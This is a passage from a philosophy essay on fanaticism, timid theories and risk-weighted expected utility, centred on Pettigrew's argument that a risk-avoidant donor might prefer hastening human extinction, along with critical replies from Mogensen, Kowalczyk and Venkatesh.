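Some problems affect every timid theory. Suppose a theory says that saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.1 is at least as good as saving any number with probability 0.099. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a machine that has a 0.1 chance of being activated and then saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make it save 10,000 instead, with a 1% chance of failure, in which case it would still save 999. This seems an obvious improvement. Her next offer is 100,000, or 998 if the machine fails, and so on. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1003 people with probability 0.099 and otherwise saves nobody. The theory has to reject at least one change, although each multiplies the likely benefit by ten and loses at most one life in a case 99 times less likely.

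Timid theories also make choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. The cutoff at 0.00001 gives a stark example. Suppose there is a 0.00001 chance that another galaxy contains a million happy people. You can do one of two things:

- **Option B** creates a million happy people here with probability 10^-18, in a case where the other galaxy is empty.
- **Option C** creates a trillion times as many with probability 0.00001, in exactly the case where the other galaxy has its million.

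The theory ranks B above C, even though C seems far better. Under B, the total chance that at least a million people exist is just above the cutoff. Under C, the chance that anyone exists is exactly at the cutoff, so the theory gives C no weight.

### Whether to accept fanaticism instead

Wilkinson thinks that drawbacks like these are worse than fanaticism. He argues that if one gamble is better than another, it should still be better when every payoff is multiplied by the same amount. The ceiling on utility violates this principle. The agent who refuses to swap 100,000 years at 0.995 for a million at 0.994 would swap 100 years for 1,000 at the same odds. A cutoff satisfies the principle but makes the theory extremely sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Wilkinson's footnote lists Buchak's theory among those that avoid fanaticism without bounded utility, which is wrong if the risk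 function is strictly increasing.

He also thinks that what happened in ancient Egypt shouldn't affect a choice that can't change it, but under the ceiling it can affect the choice. If utility depends on all the happy years anyone ever lives, and history already contains a billion of them, then x/(x + 100) is almost a straight line over the range of the early deals. The agent who refused deal 6 now takes it.

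Wilkinson's last argument, the Indology objection, also applies to theories without a ceiling. Suppose you are unsure how much value there was in the ancient Indus Valley, with substantial chances of extreme values in both directions. If you add this uncertain amount to both a sure good and a long shot with a large enough prize, the long shot can become at least as likely as the sure good to reach every level of total value, and more likely to reach some. By the principle of stochastic dominance, the long shot is then better. But under an anti-fanatical theory, the long shot would be no better once you learned the true amount, whatever it was. Wilkinson finds it irrational to need years of research before adopting a verdict you can already predict.

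Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the principle behind this objection also counts against fanaticism. Under this principle, if one option won't be better than another no matter what you learn, it isn't better now. Fanaticism implies that some gambles are better than any of their own prizes. Suppose two such gambles are independent, and the second has slightly larger prizes. The second is better by stochastic dominance. But once you learn its outcome, you have a finite prize, which is no better than the first gamble, still unplayed. The principle then implies that the second gamble isn't better now, so Wilkinson's premises can't all be true.

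Russell makes a similar reply about distant galaxies. If only the number of happy lives counts, stochastic dominance conflicts with a general principle that unaffected events never matter. Let W be a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2^n lives if the first head comes on toss n. Gambles X and Y also depend on one extra coin toss. X creates one life on heads and 2w − 1 lives on tails, where w is the number of lives W creates, and Y does the reverse. X and Y each have the same probabilities as W, but with one life fewer in every outcome, so W is better than either. If unaffected events never matter, two copies of W that depend on the same tosses, one here and one in a distant galaxy, are better than X and Y together. But X and Y together always create exactly as many lives as the two copies of W, so the two pairs are equally good if only the number of lives counts.

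A principle restricted to gambles with finitely many outcomes avoids the contradiction and still supports fanaticism, but Russell doubts there is a good reason to accept it without also accepting the general principle. He doesn't decide whether fanaticism is true. Barrett is more confident, and argues that the problems no moderate theory can avoid also arise for fanatics in nearly the same form.

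Wilkinson's case is weaker still for REU, because accepting fanaticism doesn't remove the inconsistencies he complains about. With r(p) = p², a 1% background chance of a good future, which the donor could not affect, was enough to make her switch from the charity to the research project. The Indology objection also applies to her. She prefers Charity A to Charity Z, but if she is uncertain enough about how many happy lives there are elsewhere, stochastic dominance requires her to choose Z. Once she learns the number, whatever it is, she goes back to A.

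## Applying the theory to the risk of human extinction

With r(p) = p², Barrett's research project was worth far more when it added to an existing chance of a good outcome than when it offered the only chance. Work to prevent human extinction may be similar, because the chance of a good future may already be high.

Let a good future be worth V, let extinction be worth 0, and let q be the chance of the good future. Raising q by a small amount d changes the REU from r(q)V to r(q + d)V, an increase of about r′(q)dV, where r′(q) is the slope of the risk function at q. Under EU the slope is 1 everywhere. With r(p) = p² it is 2q. If V is 10^16 lives and d is one in a billion, the increase is worth:

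| Chance of a good future beforehand | Slope r′(q) | Value of the increase, in lives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 16 million |
| 0.5 | 1 | 10 million |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 200,000 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 |

Under EU, the increase is worth 10 million lives in every row. (In the last row the slope is zero, so the value is calculated directly as r(d)V.) The last row is a long shot, and the donor with r(p) = p² places almost no value on it. But if she thinks humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and doing well, she values the increase 60% more than an EU donor does, because extinction is then an unlikely worst outcome and she gives such outcomes extra weight.

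### Insurance and lottery tickets

Buchak reaches a similar conclusion about charitable giving. Suppose that the world faces a small chance of something terrible, such as nuclear war, with a utility of −100, and a small chance of something wonderful, such as settling other galaxies, with a utility of 100. Otherwise the utility is 0. A donor can support one of three programmes, each of which adds 1 unit of expected utility:

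- **A health programme** adds slightly more than 1 unit in the ordinary case.
- **Existential insurance**, such as a campaign to abolish nuclear weapons, lowers the chance of the terrible event by 0.01.
- **An existential lottery ticket**, such as a programme to colonise Mars, raises the chance of the wonderful event by 0.01.

A risk-avoidant donor prefers the insurance to the health programme and the health programme to the lottery ticket, while a risk-inclined donor ranks them in the opposite order. For example, if the terrible and wonderful events each start with a probability of 0.1, a donor with r(p) = p² values the insurance at 1.81 units, the health programme at 1 and the lottery ticket at 0.21.

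When the three programmes are equally good on average, no risk-avoidant or risk-inclined donor puts the safe, proven health programme first. Buchak thinks ambiguity aversion, a reluctance to rely on probabilities that one can't pin down, could lead a donor to do so. We know much more about what bednets achieve than about how far a campaign lowers the chance of nuclear war. For someone who is both risk-avoidant and ambiguity-averse, the choice between insurance and health depends on which attitude is stronger.

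The campaign counts as insurance only because the risk of war already exists. Buchak notes that some donors may care about the difference their own money makes. Such a donor would see the campaign as a 1% chance of gaining 100 units, and with r(p) = p² she would value it at 0.01, far less than a sure unit of health. If she cares instead about how the whole world turns out, she would value the same campaign at 1.81. A risk-avoidant donor therefore has to decide which of these she cares about before she can use the theory to choose where to give.

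### A future worse than extinction

In these results, extinction, or something like it, is the worst possible outcome. Pettigrew considers what follows if humanity might survive but be miserable. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to secure a long and good future for humanity. His model has four possible futures, and one unit of utility is one year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column gives each future's weight when r(x) = x^1.5.

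| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy: a billion years, 10 billion people at a time | 10^19 | 10^-5 | 3.2 × 10^-8 |
| Middling: long but mediocre, or happier but shorter | 10^11 | about 0.99 | about 0.985 |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 0.01 | about 0.015 |
| Long and miserable: a billion years of unremitting suffering for most people | −10^19 | 10^-7 | 1.5 × 10^-7 |

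Pettigrew grants longtermists that the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one, because human well-being has improved so much over the past thousand years. A donor can do nothing or give to one of two charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, while the Quiet End Foundation raises it by the same amount through a peaceful and painless end to humanity. The chances of the other three futures rise or fall in proportion.

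Under EU, the Happy Future Fund ranks first by a wide margin. The donation adds about a billion units, whereas Pettigrew estimates that saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life. Using r(x) = x^1.5 reverses the ranking, so that the Quiet End Foundation comes first, doing nothing second, and the Happy Future Fund last.

The reason is that preventing extinction makes both of the long futures slightly more likely. A donation to the Happy Future Fund has three effects:

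| Effect of the donation | Value under EU | Value when r(x) = x^1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The long happy future becomes more likely | +1,010 million | +4.8 million |
| The middling future replaces extinction | +1 million | +1.5 million |
| The long miserable future becomes more likely | −10 million | −15.2 million |
| Total | about +1,001 million | about −8.9 million |

Risk-avoidance removes almost all of the value of the best outcome, a long happy future, and raises the weight of the worst outcome, a long miserable future, by half. The miserable future ends up with nearly five times the weight of the happy one.

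Adopting REU does not free the donor from fanaticism, because a different tiny probability, that of a miserable future, now determines her choices. Giving to the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of that future by about one in a trillion and raises the chance of extinction by about ten million times as much. She accepts the exchange because the miserable future is so bad. She would even accept certain extinction, since with r(x) = x^1.5 the status quo has an REU of about −1.1 trillion, while extinction within a century has a utility of 10,000. She would therefore give up a 99% chance of a middling future to remove a one-in-ten-million chance of a miserable one.

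### How much depends on the numbers

The reversal doesn't require extreme caution. Preventing extinction ranks below doing nothing once the exponent in the risk function exceeds about 1.41. Someone with that exponent values a 50% chance of 100 units the same as about 38 units for certain, which seems like an ordinary level of caution.

Pettigrew finds that, for exponents of 1.5 and above, the Quiet End Foundation ranks above the Happy Future Fund whatever the initial chance of extinction, and whether a donation changes that chance by one in ten million or one in a hundred. He argues that counting animals or digital minds doesn't help the Happy Future Fund, because a larger population would mean more suffering in the miserable future as well as more happiness in the happy one.

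Other assumptions affect the result more. The long happy future might contain art, science and other goods whose value goes beyond the pleasure they give, while the miserable future contains nothing equally bad. With an exponent of 1.5, preventing extinction again beats doing nothing if the best future is about 2.9 times as good as the worst is bad. (Pettigrew puts the figure at about 2.5.) With an exponent of 1.6, the best future has to be more than eight times as good. One could also say that human existence is valuable in itself, which would make even the miserable future less bad. Pettigrew rejects this because he thinks humanity's value lies in what people can do, such as loving one another or creating things, and people in the miserable future don't do these things.

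The probability of the miserable future matters at least as much. If it is one in a hundred million rather than one in ten million, the exponent has to exceed about 1.94 before preventing extinction becomes worse than doing nothing. It is hard to think of evidence that could show which probability is right.

Pettigrew also supposes that both charities spend some of their money on making the future better if there is one. He assumes this work makes the middling future n times as likely relative to the miserable one, and the happy future 2n times as likely. With an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund soon comes out ahead as n grows. With 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and with 2 it is still ahead at 9. His conclusion therefore survives some changes to the model but not others.

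### Choosing for other people

Pettigrew offers two arguments for using a risk-avoidant function in ethics. In the first, morality determines how good each outcome is, but each donor applies her own attitude to risk. A sufficiently risk-averse donor should then hasten extinction, while a risk-neutral donor should still give to the Happy Future Fund. In the second, we should take account of other people's attitudes to risk when our choices affect them. Since most people are risk-averse, even a risk-neutral donor may then have to hasten extinction.

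The second argument starts from Buchak's Risk Principle. Under this principle, when you choose for someone else, you should use his attitude to risk if you know it, and otherwise the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, retells Buchak's example of an acquaintance who has either a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm completely but make a pulled muscle intensely painful, while ice would leave him in mild or moderate pain either way. If you don't know his attitude to risk, it seems you should use ice. Buchak concludes that we should be very risk-avoidant in decisions that mainly affect future people, such as those about climate change. But according to the published version of Mogensen's paper (2024), Buchak suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of outcomes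 as about the better half is close to the most risk-avoidant attitude that is reasonable. That makes r(1/2) equal to 1/6, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.6.

Pettigrew thinks the Risk Principle goes too far. Even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that your acquaintance was extremely cautious, it would still require you to choose as if he were. He would instead combine the attitudes to risk that the affected people have, or might have, and give extra weight to the more cautious ones. He imagines eight climbers roped together below a dangerous stretch. They agree about the odds and how good or bad each outcome would be, but five would go on and three would turn back. The leader can't consult them, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back. He limits the rule to choices that might cause harm, since it seems fine to take a cautious friend on a holiday that will be either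 good or wonderful.

Pettigrew doesn't settle how to combine people's attitudes, but he suggests a weighted average of their risk functions. This suggestion works against his conclusion. An option's REU under a weighted average of risk functions is the same weighted average of its REUs under each function. A risk-neutral person values the donation to the Happy Future Fund at about +1 billion units, and a person with r(x) = x^1.5 values it at about −9 million. If risk-neutral people get just 1% of the total weight, the group prefers the Happy Future Fund. Even if everyone else is more cautious, with an exponent of 2.6, 3% is enough. He would need a rule that gives cautious people nearly all the weight, or one that combines people's attitudes in some other way.

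Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, question whether we should defer to other people's risk attitudes at all. For Buchak, a risk attitude is a person's judgement about how to pursue her goals, and someone else who wants to promote her interests may have little reason to adopt it unless he is her legal proxy or elected representative. They also explain the climbing case more simply, by saying that the leader shouldn't impose a serious risk of harm on people who haven't agreed to it. The same principle explains why a doctor may perform a risky but beneficial procedure on a consenting patient without knowing her attitude to risk. I find their explanation more convincing than Pettigrew's, because it doesn't require us to favour cautious people over bold ones.

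Mogensen objects in a working paper that Pettigrew's method doesn't respect people's attitudes to risk, even if we accept that we should. In a simple case, you can either give two people 5 units of welfare each or flip a coin that will give one of them 11 and the other nothing. Both have r(p) = p², so each values the coin flip at 2.75 and would rather have the 5. But the flip always produces a total of 11, while the sure option produces 10, so a rule that applies a risk function to total welfare ranks the flip higher. To respect their caution, you would have to work out each person's REU first and then add the results.

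Pettigrew replies to this kind of case that any plausible theory aimed at the greatest total welfare will sometimes override what everyone prefers. According to Mogensen's summary, he adds in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) that our choice of risk function is the only thing we need to justify to the people affected, since morality can settle the utilities and evidence can settle the probabilities. Mogensen answers that consequentialism, the view that only the goodness of outcomes matters when deciding what to do, gives us no reason to justify the risk function to anyone. Such a reason would have to come from respect for persons, and it is hard to see how respect could allow us to choose the option that both people like less.

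### People who may never exist

Adding up each person's REU doesn't work when a choice affects who will exist. Mogensen argues that a person who exists in only some of the possible futures has no level of welfare in the others, so we can't calculate that person's REU. Counting only the people who are certain to exist would leave out nearly everyone in the distant future. We could instead treat non-existence as a welfare level of zero, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare.

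Another option is to calculate each person's REU within each possible population and then apply the risk function again across populations. Mogensen shows that, on this method, adding a happy person can make a gamble worse. In his example, three states of the world are equally likely and everyone has r(p) = p². The total welfare in the three states is 4, 10 and 10, with a different population in each, so the gamble is worth 4 + (4/9)(6), or about 6.67. Now add a person with welfare 1 to the third state, which gives it the same population as the second. The method must then treat these two states as one event, so it applies the risk function to each person's welfare within that event. This lowers the event's value to 5.25 and the whole gamble's to about 4.56, although nobody is worse off in any state.

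Kowalczyk and Venkatesh raise the related problem that our choices can also affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose you can have a child in your twenties or a different child in your thirties. The first is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy, and would grow up risk-averse. The second is certain to have a satisfactory life, and would grow up risk-seeking. The first child's attitude favours the safe option of waiting, and the second child's favours the gamble of not waiting, so whichever child you have, that child's attitude implies that you should have had the other.

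You might try to avoid this by judging each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if you took it, but this rule can favor an option that is worse for them. Suppose that a child has the same even chance of great happiness or unhappiness wherever you live. The child would become risk-averse in the suburbs and risk-seeking in the city. Happy or unhappy, the child's life would be slightly worse in the city. Under the rule, you should still move to the city, because the risk-seeking child would value the gamble more highly.

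Pettigrew anticipates some of this difficulty and proposes that if we would reject a risky option on behalf of each possible population, considered separately, we should also reject it when we don't know which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-averse, and point out that the puzzles return if some populations are merely more risk-averse than others.

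### Whether extinction is the best way to avoid misery

None of this affects Pettigrew's first argument, in which a donor uses her own risk function. But Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that even if she cares above all about avoiding a miserable future, she could work on its causes directly, for example by opposing permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. For any given reduction in the chance of misery, it is better to make a middling or happy future more likely than to make extinction more likely. With Pettigrew's numbers and r(x) = x^1.5, this direct work would match the Quiet End Foundation if it shifted only about six millionths of the miserable future's current probability to the middling future.

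Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that a painless extinction is possible. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children. More realistic routes to extinction, such as war, climate catastrophe or dangerous AI, could leave survivors in a worse world, raising the chance of the outcome the donor most wants to avoid. This seems to me a strong objection to any practical use of Pettigrew's argument, though it doesn't settle what a cautious donor should do if she could choose a painless extinction.

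Their last example shows that risk-avoidance can also remove a reason to delay extinction. Suppose there is a 30% chance that civilisations on Earth and a nearby planet both become dystopias, and a 70% chance that both become utopias. A utopia is worth 100, a dystopia −100 and an extinct planet 0. With r(p) = p², the gamble on either planet is worth −2, so a cautious agent would rather have both planets extinct. She can end life on Earth now, or wait for a technology that has an even chance of letting her prevent civilisation on the other planet too. Acting now has an REU of −2 and waiting has an REU of −15.5, so she prefers to act now, even though waiting might let her remove a second gamble that she considers bad. Waiting halves the chance of a utopia on the other planet from 0.7 to 0.35, which cuts the utopia's weight from 0.49 to about 0.12. The dystopia's weight falls much less, from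 0.51 to about 0.28.

Pettigrew is unsure what to conclude from his argument. Perhaps people who want to maximise total happiness should hasten extinction, or perhaps they are wrong about what makes a future good, about consequentialism or about how to handle risk. He suspects that the argument's conclusion is false, but he can't say which premise is wrong.
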